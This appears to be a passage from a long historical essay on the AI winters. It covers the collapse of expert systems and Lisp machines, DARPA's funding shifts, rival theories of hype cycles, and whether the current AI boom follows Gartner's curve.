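DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme to build an electronic assistant for air force pilots, battle management software for the navy, and robotic vehicles for the army. The programme also funded faster chips and new computer designs.

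DARPA's managers disagreed about naming those products. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought the technology was too uncertain to promise particular applications. Cooper also knew it was uncertain, but he believed he had to name some to get a bigger budget. He got the money, with spending due to rise from $50 million to $95 million in 1985. But naming applications made the programme easier to declare a failure than a general computing programme would have been, because anyone could check whether a vehicle drove itself.

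The programme also depended on its planners' assumption that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster computers. That was wrong for expert systems, whose main problem was their rules.

### Why companies gave up on expert systems

Users found expert systems brittle, meaning that they failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) gave part of the reason in *Expert Systems* during the boom. The typical system held ready-made tactics for one narrow task instead of the principles behind them, and often had no record of the limits of its knowledge. Without such a record, it applied its rules even to strange cases that a human specialist may have recognized as strange.

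Adding rules made the systems less brittle but harder to maintain. A set of 480 rules contains about 115,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and a set ten times as large contains about 11.5 million. Most pairs never affect the same case, but an engineer who changes a rule has to find out which ones do. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) cites a paper that XCON's builders presented in 1987 about coping with "a very large rulebase". Middlesex reports that XCON needed expensive rewriting.

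DEC also kept launching new products, so the rules were never finished. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Companies had bought these programs to reduce their dependence on experts, but Haigh points out that they then had to hire new experts to maintain them. The boom had raised these experts' wages.

A rough calculation shows why this could be worthwhile for DEC and for hardly anybody else. If each of the 59 people cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $5.9 million, well below even Middlesex's estimate of the savings. A smaller manufacturer with an equally complicated range of products and a tenth of DEC's orders would need about as many rules, and so about as many people, but it would save only $4 million on DEC's own figures and lose money. Savings grow with the number of decisions a system makes, while the cost of maintenance depends on how many rules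 there are and how often they change. Early successes at very large companies were therefore a poor guide to the size of the market.

Senator adds that many systems automated too little of a person's work. If diagnosis takes a tenth of a doctor's time, even a perfect diagnostic program can free at most a tenth of it. Companies also had trouble connecting stand-alone expert systems to their databases.

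John McDermott had said that customers would stay if a reasonable share of the systems helped them. Most of these customers could have had realistic expectations of AI and still concluded that it cost more than it saved.

Shells sold badly because they left out the expensive part, the knowledge. Customers wanted systems that already contained the rules for their trade. Senator lists what happened to the four best-known companies:

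| Company | Main business | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Consulting and shells | Spun off its government work, and closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| Inference Corporation | A shell called ART | Sold in 1999 |
| Carnegie Group, which John McDermott helped to found | Consulting and tools | Sold in 1998 to Logica, Jackie Fenn's former employer |
| IntelliCorp | A shell called KEE | Moved KEE to ordinary PCs, and sold its assets in 2019 |

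All four companies lasted until at least 1998, so they avoided Drew McDermott's worst case, in which every start-up fails within five years. But they were the strongest, and many smaller companies presumably disappeared much sooner.

### Why Lisp machines lost to ordinary computers

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to engineers of every kind, and so could spread the cost of development over far more customers. If a new processor costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 2,000 machines has to recover $10,000 on each one, while a company that sells 200,000 has to recover only $100. The larger company can also afford to design the next processor sooner.

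By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well as specialized Lisp machines, for much less money. An AI company could therefore move to Sun computers without losing any confidence in AI. The collapse of the Lisp machine market is thus weak evidence that Lisp programs had disappointed people, but it probably hurt the field's reputation because it ruined companies that investors regarded as the AI industry. Brittle programs and costly rules would have caused trouble on any computer.

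### DARPA changes course

Strategic Computing ran into trouble at about the same time. Haigh reports that its speech recognition work went well, while other projects disappointed and federal budget cuts reduced what was left. At the end of 1987 DARPA dropped the autonomous land vehicle. In the same year Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who considered expert systems little more than clever programming, took over DARPA's computing office and cut its AI spending heavily.

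DARPA's leaders had also found a new priority, supercomputers for large scientific calculations. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the standard history of the programme, the leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". Funding for computing continued, but AI was no longer central to it.

Poor results, tight budgets, and a new manager with different tastes could each explain DARPA's retreat from AI. These explanations are hard to separate because Schwartz's low opinion of AI may have come partly from the results. But speech recognition was progressing well, so results alone can't explain all the cuts. Ohlander had offered the director's enthusiasm as a guarantee of funding, but it did little to protect that funding once the people in charge had changed.

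Most federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, according to the National Research Council. A change of mind at one agency therefore mattered a great deal, as it had in the 1970s.

*ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature and that better management could not have removed the obstacles. Later work on self-driving vehicles supports this view. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon continued developing a self-driving van called Navlab, using research that DARPA had funded, and DARPA's races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s led to the first modern self-driving cars. Building a self-driving vehicle was a sensible goal, but no budget would have achieved it in 1987, when computers were hundreds of times slower.

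Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its original goals. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) attributes the difficulties of both this project and Strategic Computing to the same brittleness and lack of generality that companies had found in expert systems.

### Hendler's explanation

The American AI researcher James Hendler (2008) proposed a different set of causes in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, where he told colleagues that they could prevent a repeat if they acted at once. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises his account as three conditions that came together.

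Hendler began with American cuts in research funding in the 1970s, which he thought took five to ten years to have their full effect because projects that already had money ran their course. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because five to ten years after the speech programme ended in 1976 is 1981 to 1986, when DARPA was spending more on AI than ever. The cuts may still have mattered if they reduced the number of new researchers. A DARPA official had told Schank that the agency had more research money than scientists to spend it on, and the shortage of specialists was one reason expert systems were so expensive.

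His next condition was that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which worked in industry, and turned to subjects in which they had made less progress. The 1984 transcript supports him. Schank complained that students were starting to think a doctorate meant building another expert system, and he called commercial products "derivatives" of AI. Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran, thought AI might be better off if this kind of work split away. A field that disowns its useful products will have trouble showing its sponsors what they paid for. But expert systems had faults, and stronger endorsement from researchers would not have made the rules cheaper to maintain.

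Hendler's remaining condition was cheaper computers. Wilson interprets this as a change in who held power in research, since a laboratory with expensive machines no longer had such an advantage. The collapse of the Lisp machine companies fits this well. Hendler's account is useful because two of its conditions have nothing to do with broken promises, but it covers less about the cost of maintenance, which seems to have been the main problem for customers. Wilson also warns that judging whether such conditions are present is partly subjective.

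### Why databases succeeded

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and let users ask for what they want without saying how to find it. Both began as bold ideas that people doubted were practical. Researchers then built impressive prototypes, and university-linked start-ups sold them as software that each customer would adapt. The inventors of both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Relational databases became standard in almost every large organisation and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies, while the market for expert systems collapsed.

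Haigh attributes the difference between databases and expert systems to skills, since most companies struggled to build the expertise that expert systems required. Their contents also differed. Both a database and an expert system shell are useless when empty, but companies already had lists of customers, orders and stock that a clerk could enter. Almost no company had a list of the rules its best technician followed, and producing one took months of interviews. Every company also had a use for databases, whereas each expert system did only one task.

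Publicity for databases also ran ahead of their usefulness, as Fosdick's account of IBM's DB2 showed. Customers could wait because the finished product would clearly be worth the money. Two technologies are too few to prove a general rule, and Haigh picked them knowing how they had turned out. But the comparison counts against the idea that early hype was enough to ruin expert systems.

Some expert systems eventually became part of databases. Senator notes that Oracle and its competitors added rule processing to their products, and during the 1990s other companies sold much the same idea as "business logic".

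### How deep was the winter?

Haigh considers the slump the real AI winter and says it lasted two decades. English-language books mentioned "artificial intelligence" less and less often during the 1990s, and by 2010 the phrase was less than a third as common as at its peak. "Expert systems", which had briefly been as common, fell faster. No AI researcher won the Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

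Attendance at AI conferences also fell. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, attributed its rapid growth in the mid-1980s to early successes with expert systems. In Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, Haigh reports that combined attendance peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The drop probably exaggerates the loss of research, because many people at the 1980s meetings had come to sell something. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers, but Haigh does not give spending figures over time.

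AI gained ground in teaching. The ACM's 1968 model curriculum treated AI as an advanced elective. A 1988 task force report listed AI and robotics among nine core areas of computer science, and the 1991 curriculum recommended nine hours of lectures on them for every student. These changes probably reflected the enthusiasm of a few years earlier, since curricula change slowly. Still, Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other fields in large numbers.

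The decline was also less widespread than English-language histories suggest. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Senator counted the papers with "expert" in their titles at a conference on AI applications that companies had put into use. The word appeared in 21 of 73 titles (29 percent) from 1989 to 1991 and in 16 of 86 (19 percent) from 1992 to 1996. At the AAAI's research conference, the term disappeared from titles. Judging by these small numbers, companies seem to have kept using expert systems for some years after researchers lost interest.

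### AI under other names

Some people were already avoiding the term "AI" during the boom. In 1984 a manager from one of America's 50 largest companies told the Dark Ages panel that his group was trying to drop it, and to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems", to keep expectations down. Avoiding the term became common after the bust. *AI By Any Other Name*, a 2005 magazine article, describes suppliers who kept selling practical AI, such as credit-card fraud detection, without calling it that. Machine learning researchers were quick to say that their subject was not AI. Counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" therefore overstate how much the work declined.

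Some important research had never been called AI. IBM, for example, did not regard its work on speech recognition as AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, a group there collected statistics from large amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. Their program used no rules of grammar and guessed which word a speaker had meant from the probability that one word follows another. By 1984 it could handle 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a whole night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, similar programs were taking dictation on home computers.

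Inside AI, the failure of the rules made room for probability. Some expert systems had attached degrees of confidence to their conclusions, but they calculated them in arbitrary ways. Suppose that 1 percent of computers have a certain fault, and that a test detects 90 percent of faulty machines but also wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. An expert might well say, "If the test is positive, the machine is probably faulty." Yet the chance of a fault after a positive test is

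(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percent. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed networks that make such calculations for many connected facts at once, and published a book on them in 1988. Within a few years they were part of mainstream AI.

Neural networks returned at almost the same time as expert systems failed. A single-layer perceptron could not detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, but a network with one extra layer can. One unit fires if at least one input is on, another fires only if both are, and the output fires if the first unit does and the second doesn't. The difficulty was finding suitable weights automatically. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.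 The program then adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process with more examples.

Back-propagation needed far more data and computing power than most laboratories had. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, and from 1996 commercial machines used them to read cheques. But most of this work was done outside the famous AI laboratories, often in engineering departments, under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested. The following year a neural network from Hinton's group in Toronto easily won the leading competition in image recognition.

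## How well do the AI winters fit the model?

Most histories treat both AI winters as the downward half of a hype-disappointment cycle. The table compares each winter with three claims that this reading implies, and with the recovery that the Gartner curve adds to the cycle.

| Claim | 1970s | Late 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations outran performance | Yes | Yes, though less so for expert systems |
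| Disappointment caused the withdrawal | In part | In part |
| Money, attention and research fell together | No | Mostly, but neural networks were rising |
| The same technology later recovered | Neural networks did | Expert systems did not |

### Four claims, two episodes

AI's early leaders promised too much. *The New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was confident that laboratories would produce something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In 1976, when the 15 years were up, the best speech program had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and worked in a quiet room. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* includes both forecasts, but a collection like this picks out the boldest statements,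 so it probably overstates what the average researcher believed.

In the 1980s the gap between hopes and technical performance was just as wide for DARPA's self-driving vehicles and Japan's talking computers. It was narrower for expert systems. XCON did the job DEC wanted, and other systems gave sensible answers within their narrow fields. Buyers had mainly misjudged the cost of keeping the rules up to date, so the systems fell short of their hopes more in profits than in technical performance.

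It is harder to tell whether disappointment caused the cuts. If it did, the funder should have kept paying for similar work that had not yet failed. In 1976 DARPA stopped funding speech understanding but kept funding its main AI laboratories, which suggests that the results of the speech programme mattered. In Britain, the SRC was already worried about costs and Michie already had critics in Edinburgh, so the cuts there may have had other causes.

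DARPA did the same in 1987. While its computing office was cutting AI, another office commissioned a national study of neural networks. Jasper Lupo, the official who ordered it, wrote in the foreword to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) that "the whole field of artificial intelligence was undergoing a serious re-examination". DARPA's interest in another kind of intelligent machine suggests that it wasn't cutting AI only because it was short of money.

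Disappointment explains less of what happened elsewhere. The makers of Lisp machines lost to cheaper computers. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Strategic Computing changed its goals repeatedly and became part of a larger government programme for supercomputers and networks after about 1990.

Money, attention and research did not fall together in the 1970s. SIGART's membership nearly tripled in the years when funding had supposedly dried up, and books mentioned AI more and more often. The late 1980s fit the model much more closely. Conference attendance peaked in 1986, the Lisp machine market collapsed and DARPA cut its AI spending in 1987, and mentions of AI in books declined through the 1990s. Yet in June 1987 about 2,000 people went to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' first international conference on neural networks, and new companies were selling neural-network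 software just as the expert-system companies ran into trouble.

The recovery stage is the part of Gartner's model that fits the AI winters worst. Expert systems never regained the position they held in 1985, and rule engines survive mainly as a part of other software. Some areas of research from the earlier period did better. Neural networks, which most American funders had given up on by about 1970, became popular again in the late 1980s and came to dominate the field after 2012. DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, and machine translation is now an everyday tool. But speech recognition and machine translation recovered with different technology. Today's programs learn from huge collections of examples, unlike those of the 1960s and 1970s.

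### One name for many techniques

Whether AI as a whole recovered depends on what counts as AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that rule-based AI had 10 units of support in 1985, 3 in 1995 and 1 in 2015, while neural networks had 1, 3 and 40. The combined totals of 11, 6 and 41 show a peak, a trough and a recovery, although support for rule-based AI never recovered and support for neural networks never declined. If the neural-network researchers of 1995 called their work something else, only 3 units would be counted as AI that year, and support would seem to have fallen by 8 units since 1985 instead of 5.

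Researchers did replace the name "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "distributed agents" and "probabilistic reasoning," according to Defense Media Network. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes four lines of machine-learning research that DARPA supported, including probabilistic speech recognition and neural networks. A search of old budgets for "AI" alone would probably miss some of that money.

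The advice to Mitchell also shows that expert systems had damaged the reputation of AI researchers who had never worked on them. Employers and funders reacted to the name "AI", so it makes sense to treat AI as one thing when discussing reputation. It makes much less sense when discussing how a technology matures, because the recovery in Gartner's model comes from second- and third-generation versions of the same product. A company that bought an expert-system shell in 1990 and waited would have gained nothing from the neural-network boom two decades later.

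Pitkäranta and Hyvönen think that historians have overlooked a wave of AI because it went by other names. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed a Semantic Web, in which pages would carry labels that programs could interpret and reason about. Software agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, would use the labels to schedule meetings or make purchases. The logic and the formal definitions of concepts came from symbolic AI, and in 2008 Hendler warned of another AI winter. Yet the ACM's classification of computer science files the Semantic Web under information systems. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 timelines and diagrams of AI history, none of which mentioned the Semantic Web or software agents. When they converted the diagrams to a common scale from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest), the years from 1995 to 2010 came out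 as a winter.

Publication counts show that software agents were an active research field in those years. Google Scholar found 463 items containing the phrase "software agents" from 1990 to 1994, and 16,700 from 2005 to 2009. Agents also led to disappointment. In 1996 an enthusiast warned that companies without agent technology might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", and three years later he conceded that expectations had been too high. Between the late 2000s and the late 2010s, the phrase became half as common in English-language books, while the number of scholarly items fell by only 8 percent. Attention again dropped much faster than research, although a steady number of items is a shrinking share of scholarly publishing if the total is growing.

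Some of the other counts are much less reliable. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen report 5.94 million results for software agents with no date limits, but their counts for the exact phrase from 1970 to 2024 add up to only about 85,000. The larger figure presumably includes every document that contains both words somewhere, so their 3.41 million results for the Semantic Web are probably inflated too. They call their figures indicative, and search results don't measure funding.

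Lassila attributes the missing wave to researchers avoiding a discredited name. If that is right, research on symbolic AI recovered about ten years before the neural-network boom, and the second winter ended sooner for research than for the term "AI". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen conclude that the history of AI is best seen as many overlapping hype cycles. This describes the record better than two big waves do, but it makes the model harder to test, because almost any history can be made to fit if it is divided into enough small cycles.

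### Why expectations of AI overshoot

Mitchell blames four fallacies for the repeated overconfidence.

The first is to assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

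People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for machines, because they are unaware of how much their brains do when they see and move. Computers turned out to be better at logic puzzles and chess than at crossing a crowded room. DARPA's planners made this mistake in the 1980s when they expected a vehicle to drive itself within a few years.

AI terminology also misleads the people who use it. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later chaired the "Dark Ages" panel, complained about programmers who gave routines names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a routine G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood anything. The terms "knowledge base" and "inference engine" made it easy to forget that an expert system did not understand what a disk drive was. Mitchell finds the same problem in tests with names like "reading comprehension", on which a program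 can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.

The last fallacy she describes is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer with no body, emotions or social life would match a person if it had enough processing power and the right software. This is the most disputed of the four, because many AI researchers would call the idea a reasonable hypothesis.

The fallacies explain why forecasts tend to be too high, but not why the mood rises and falls, since people presumably reason this way in good years and bad. The first-step fallacy comes closest to explaining the timing, because each striking demonstration gives people a new first step to be excited about. The fallacies may not be needed to explain the high forecasts, either. Car makers overpromised on hydrogen without any confusion about the nature of intelligence, and AI researchers who needed grants had the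 same reasons to promise too much.

A forecast can also rest on weak reasoning and turn out nearly right. One of Mitchell's examples is a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that machines would pass human-level intelligence in the mid-2020s. The prediction looked rash when she wrote in 2021 but much less so in 2026. A list of fallacies helps to explain why a forecast failed, but it is a poor guide to which forecasts will fail.

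### Rival readings

Some scholars doubt that there was a cycle. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, argue that historians have presented a continuous controversy as alternating periods of optimism and disappointment. They define a "technological myth" as a set of beliefs about a technology that spreads through a culture, whether or not the beliefs are true. The AI myth includes the beliefs that the brain is equivalent to a computer and that people will soon be able to build a thinking machine. Critics have attacked these beliefs since the early 1960s, when optimism was at its height. Magazines such as *New Scientist* and *Scientific American* printed their objections alongside articles by enthusiasts.

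Ballatore and Natale think the dispute over whether a thinking machine is possible helps AI. Because nobody can settle it, each side always has a reason to answer the other, and the subject stays in the news. They compare AI to parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, which the sociologist David Hess says depends on controversy to exist. In their view, failure, doubt and winters are a permanent part of AI.

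This reading suits the 1970s, when books attacking AI helped make the phrase more common. It also explains why the idea of AI survived two periods in which many of its products failed. But if controversy was constant, it cannot explain why DARPA doubled its spending in the mid-1980s and cut it in 1987. The managers who bought expert systems also had little interest in whether machines could think. They wanted to know whether the programs would save money, and they found out. To show that controversy sustains a field, Ballatore and Natale would also need to look at equally controversial fields that died.

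Galanos accepts that there were surges of hype but doubts that they fade away in disillusionment. Galanos argues that hype moves from one social group to another, either because specialists rename their techniques or because people without technical training take up the subject. The evidence comes from documents about the earlier booms and from interviews with 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom, most held between 2017 and 2019. The specialists agreed only that they disagreed about what AI was. Galanos found that prominent people from outside the field had dominated the public debates that shaped opinion and government policy, and that few of the specialists had taken part.

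In the summer of 1987, hype seems to have moved from expert systems to neural networks. To be sure that the same hype moved, rather than new hype starting as the old faded, a historian would need to know whether the same investors, journalists and officials switched their attention. The interviews are better evidence about the recent boom than about earlier ones, because people questioned in 2017 were experiencing the new enthusiasm but had to recall the old from memory. Even where hype did move, people in the field it left, such as knowledge engineers working on expert systems, still went through an ordinary bust and could lose their jobs.

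Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, instead finds an almost exactly regular cycle, with peaks around 1958, 1988 and 2018. Early triumphs bring extravagant claims, philosophers attack them, and unexpected difficulties follow. The first triumphs were the perceptron and programs that proved theorems in logic, and Dreyfus replied by comparing AI to alchemy. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best serve as the hardware on which symbolic reasoning runs. By 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus was listing ten weaknesses of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, including its need for vast amounts of data and its inability to tell causes from correlations.

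Chauvet is right that the same objections return, especially about common sense and the use of context. His dates are less convincing. Dreyfus published his comparison with alchemy in 1965, seven years after the supposed first peak. The second peak, 1988, fell in the middle of the collapse of expert systems, which the standard chronology counts as the second winter. Chauvet is tracking a scholarly argument, much of it about neural networks, rather than AI funding. Three peaks also give only two intervals, which is too few to establish a regular cycle. Dreyfus led the attack in both of the first two rounds, which counts against reading a 30-year cycle as each generation forgetting the last dispute.

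### Do people who remember a bust behave differently?

The DARPA neural-network study is a rare record of people planning a new programme with an old failure in mind. From October 1987 to February 1988, panels of specialists heard about 250 presentations. The study's director, Bernard Widrow, a Stanford engineer who had worked on neural networks since about 1960, wrote that hype "casts a dark shadow" over the field. Three former DARPA directors sat on the steering committee, including George Heilmeier, who had run the agency when it dropped its speech-understanding research. Robert Cooper, who had launched Strategic Computing, reviewed that programme's history for the panels. The physicist Richard Feynman asked what neural networks were good for, how anybody knew, and how well other methods did the same job.

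The panel on applications found 77 neural-network applications, of which only four were in use or being installed. One was a single artificial neuron that steadied voice signals on nearly all long-distance telephone lines, and another recognised 100 spoken words. A network that classified vowels made as many mistakes as the best conventional program. MIT Lincoln Laboratory expected neural networks to find a "niche" beside databases and expert systems. This was far more modest than the Navy's hopes of 1958, but it underestimated how widely neural networks would eventually be used.

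In other ways the study resembled the booms before it. Lupo thought neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. The hardware panel expected machines to process about a trillion connections a second within five or six years, but ordinary graphics chips did not reach that speed until about 2008. Many panel members were neural-network researchers themselves. One of the people judging the applications came from Nestor, whose program for assessing loan applicants was among the four in use.

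Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported in 1988 that the study had also suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. That is $50 million a year, about what DARPA had been spending on all of Strategic Computing before the 1985 increase. The final report used the memory of the last bust to argue for support. It called 1960 to 1980 the "wilderness years" of neural networks and warned that without better computers the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

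DARPA seems to have been more careful than its advisers. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that the agency would begin with a two-year programme of "seed grants", whereas Strategic Computing had started as a ten-year plan with named military products. Its officials may have learned a lesson, or the reason may only be that budgets were tight and agencies often start a new field with a trial.

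Officials' caution did not dampen enthusiasm elsewhere. According to Popular Science's *From the archives*, more than 100 companies were working on neural networks. Pennisi reported that courses at Caltech and elsewhere were turning away graduate students. Many newcomers were too young to have lost anything in the earlier bust.

Newcomers also gave different reasons for joining. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) cites Rappa and Debackere's (1990) survey of more than 700 neural-network researchers. Those who had joined before the hype were more likely to say that the subject was intellectually compelling, while those who joined during it gave more weight to recent successes, other people's good opinions, funding and financial rewards. People may misremember their motives, and the survey included only veterans who had stayed through the lean years. Still,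 the answers fit the idea that a boom attracts people who will leave when it ends.

Work's interviews with 12 machine-learning researchers suggest that knowing about past busts can make people calmer instead of more careful. Most of them thought the flow of researchers from universities to companies was part of a cycle and would eventually reverse, so they saw no reason to worry. One older academic, who had lived through the last crash, wondered what could be done to "soften the landing on the other side of this thing". The sample was small and made up of people who had recommended one another.

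Remembering a bust also does not remove the reasons for overpromising. Galanos's interviewees complained that hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear too much, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. A researcher who holds back while her competitors promise freely may lose the grant, so restraint works only if most researchers show it or funders reward it.

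### What the winter metaphor adds, and where it misleads

The word "winter" is useful mainly because it conveys that a bust harms good work along with bad, as frost kills healthy plants along with sick ones. Senator observes that commercial hopes drive AI's booms, but that the busts also hit research funding and research topics. In the late 1980s, a graduate student with good ideas about machine vision could suffer because a bank had wasted money on an expert system. "Market correction" and "budget cut" do not convey this spread from one part of a field to another. "Winter" also gives people who have never seen a bust a short, memorable warning.

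The winter metaphor misleads by suggesting that AI declined everywhere and stopped making progress. AI spending and publications were rising in South Korea when American funding fell. Haigh, who wrote a history of the period for Communications of the ACM, concluded that AI became more varied because loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. Probability entered mainstream AI and neural networks learned to read cheques during the years that the diagrams mark as winters. Galanos similarly argues that today's boom could not have happened if the techniques had stopped developing.

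AI winters also differ from seasons in that officials at the SRC and DARPA chose to cut AI funding and could have chosen differently. Real winters come every year and are followed by spring, but the two AI winters began about 13 years apart, and that single interval is almost no help in predicting when the next one will come, or whether there will be one.

The people who first used the phrase "AI winter" may not have had a recurring cycle in mind. In 1984 the phrase echoed "nuclear winter", which does not recur like a season and would happen only if people caused it.

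## Does the present AI boom follow the curve?

In *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi expected the inflated hopes of the 2010s to give way to a more sober view of what AI could do. Newspaper coverage was already falling. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. They found very few until 2015, after which the number rose from 2016, peaked in 2019 and then dropped.

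The same study examined the tone of 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, during the dip. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, including whether it stressed benefits or costs, and whether it contained "hype rhetoric" (extremely positive expectations) or "disappointment rhetoric" (complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations). The coders agreed closely on a test sample.

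Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment. Disappointment was the more common of the two and sometimes reached the headline, while hype usually took up a sentence or two linked to people developing the product. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 percent of articles, and costs were more prominent in 37 percent. Among articles whose only sources had a stake in the product, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. That gap doesn't prove that the sources swayed the reporters, because a journalist covering a product launch will naturally interview the makers.

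Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the newspapers' coverage of AI that year showed mild disappointment. Three elite newspapers are a narrow sample, and the coded articles all predate today's boom. But they do show that a trough in press coverage can be a poor guide to what comes next. On 29 June 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* warned that the hype about AI didn't always match reality. Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and coverage rose sharply in 2023. Someone who had recognised Gartner's trough in mid-2022 would have expected a slow climb to a modest plateau, not a much larger boom.

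The Economist's 2024 article on AI's fading hype warned that a recovery was far from certain, but it did not forecast an AI winter. It cited Census Bureau figures showing that 4.8 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods or services, down from 5.4 percent earlier that year. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* described a growing number of banks and research firms that thought AI companies had greatly overpromised.

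AI use then rose instead of falling. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) put the Census figure at a quarter of American businesses. The Census Bureau has since widened its question to cover any business function, which accounts for part of the increase but is unlikely to explain all of a fivefold rise.

### More money in the trough

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). It reached the chart's "peak of inflated expectations" in 2023. iTnews' *Generative AI hits peak of inflated expectations on Gartner Hype Cycle* reported that Gartner expected transformational benefits within two to five years, or by 2028.

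In August 2024 Gartner placed generative AI "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations", as companies turned from the models to uses that would earn a return. Gartner's separate AI chart that summer showed it just reaching the edge of the Trough of Disillusionment, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). It was in the trough by August 2025, when BigDATAwire (2025) reported that many projects were stalling and that only 43 percent of organisations considered their data ready for AI. It was still there in September 2026, according to Kitson's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (2026).

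The dots have therefore moved in the expected order so far, though Gartner's way of placing them makes this weak evidence for the curve.

In January 2026 Gartner announced that AI would be in the trough "throughout 2026", but in the same press release it forecast that AI spending would grow by 44 percent that year, to $2.52 trillion. It raised the forecast to $2.59 trillion in May and to $2.7 trillion by September. Part of the last increase may come from broader counting, because Kitson reports that Gartner had added consumer agents and assistants.

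In March 2025 John-David Lovelock, the Gartner analyst behind these forecasts, said in a company release that expectations of generative AI were declining because so many trials failed, while the developers of the models were investing billions a year. He called this a paradox and expected it to last through 2026, which it has.

The paradox goes away if the companies that buy AI are disappointed and the companies that build it are not. Gartner's clients are mostly companies that buy technology, and the dots on its curve reflect their mood. Most of the money spent on AI comes from companies that sell technology. In its May forecast, Gartner estimated that infrastructure, which vendors pay for, would make up more than 45 percent of AI spending over the next several years, and thought that ordinary companies had yet to spend as much as they could.

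Gartner also places different kinds of AI at different points on the curve. Its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* put agentic AI at the peak in the same year that AI was supposedly in the trough. An AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, with little supervision. Only 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents, but more than 60 percent expected to within two years. A Gartner speaker had earlier put computer vision on the plateau and expected some other kinds of AI never to leave the trough. Hype seems to have moved from chatbots to agents, much as Galanos would expect. In 1987 neural networks were a rival to expert systems, but most of today's agents run on the same large language models as chatbots, so money for one also supports the other.

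Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean outlet Digital Today, wrote that Gartner had assessed 30 technologies for its 2026 generative AI chart and placed none on the plateau. Applications such as coding assistants were still on the slope, although more than half of their target market had already adopted them. Under Linden and Fenn's 2003 rule, a technology reaches the plateau at about 30 percent adoption. Either Gartner has changed the rule, or its analysts have placed these applications too early on the curve.

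### Did AI do less than people expected?

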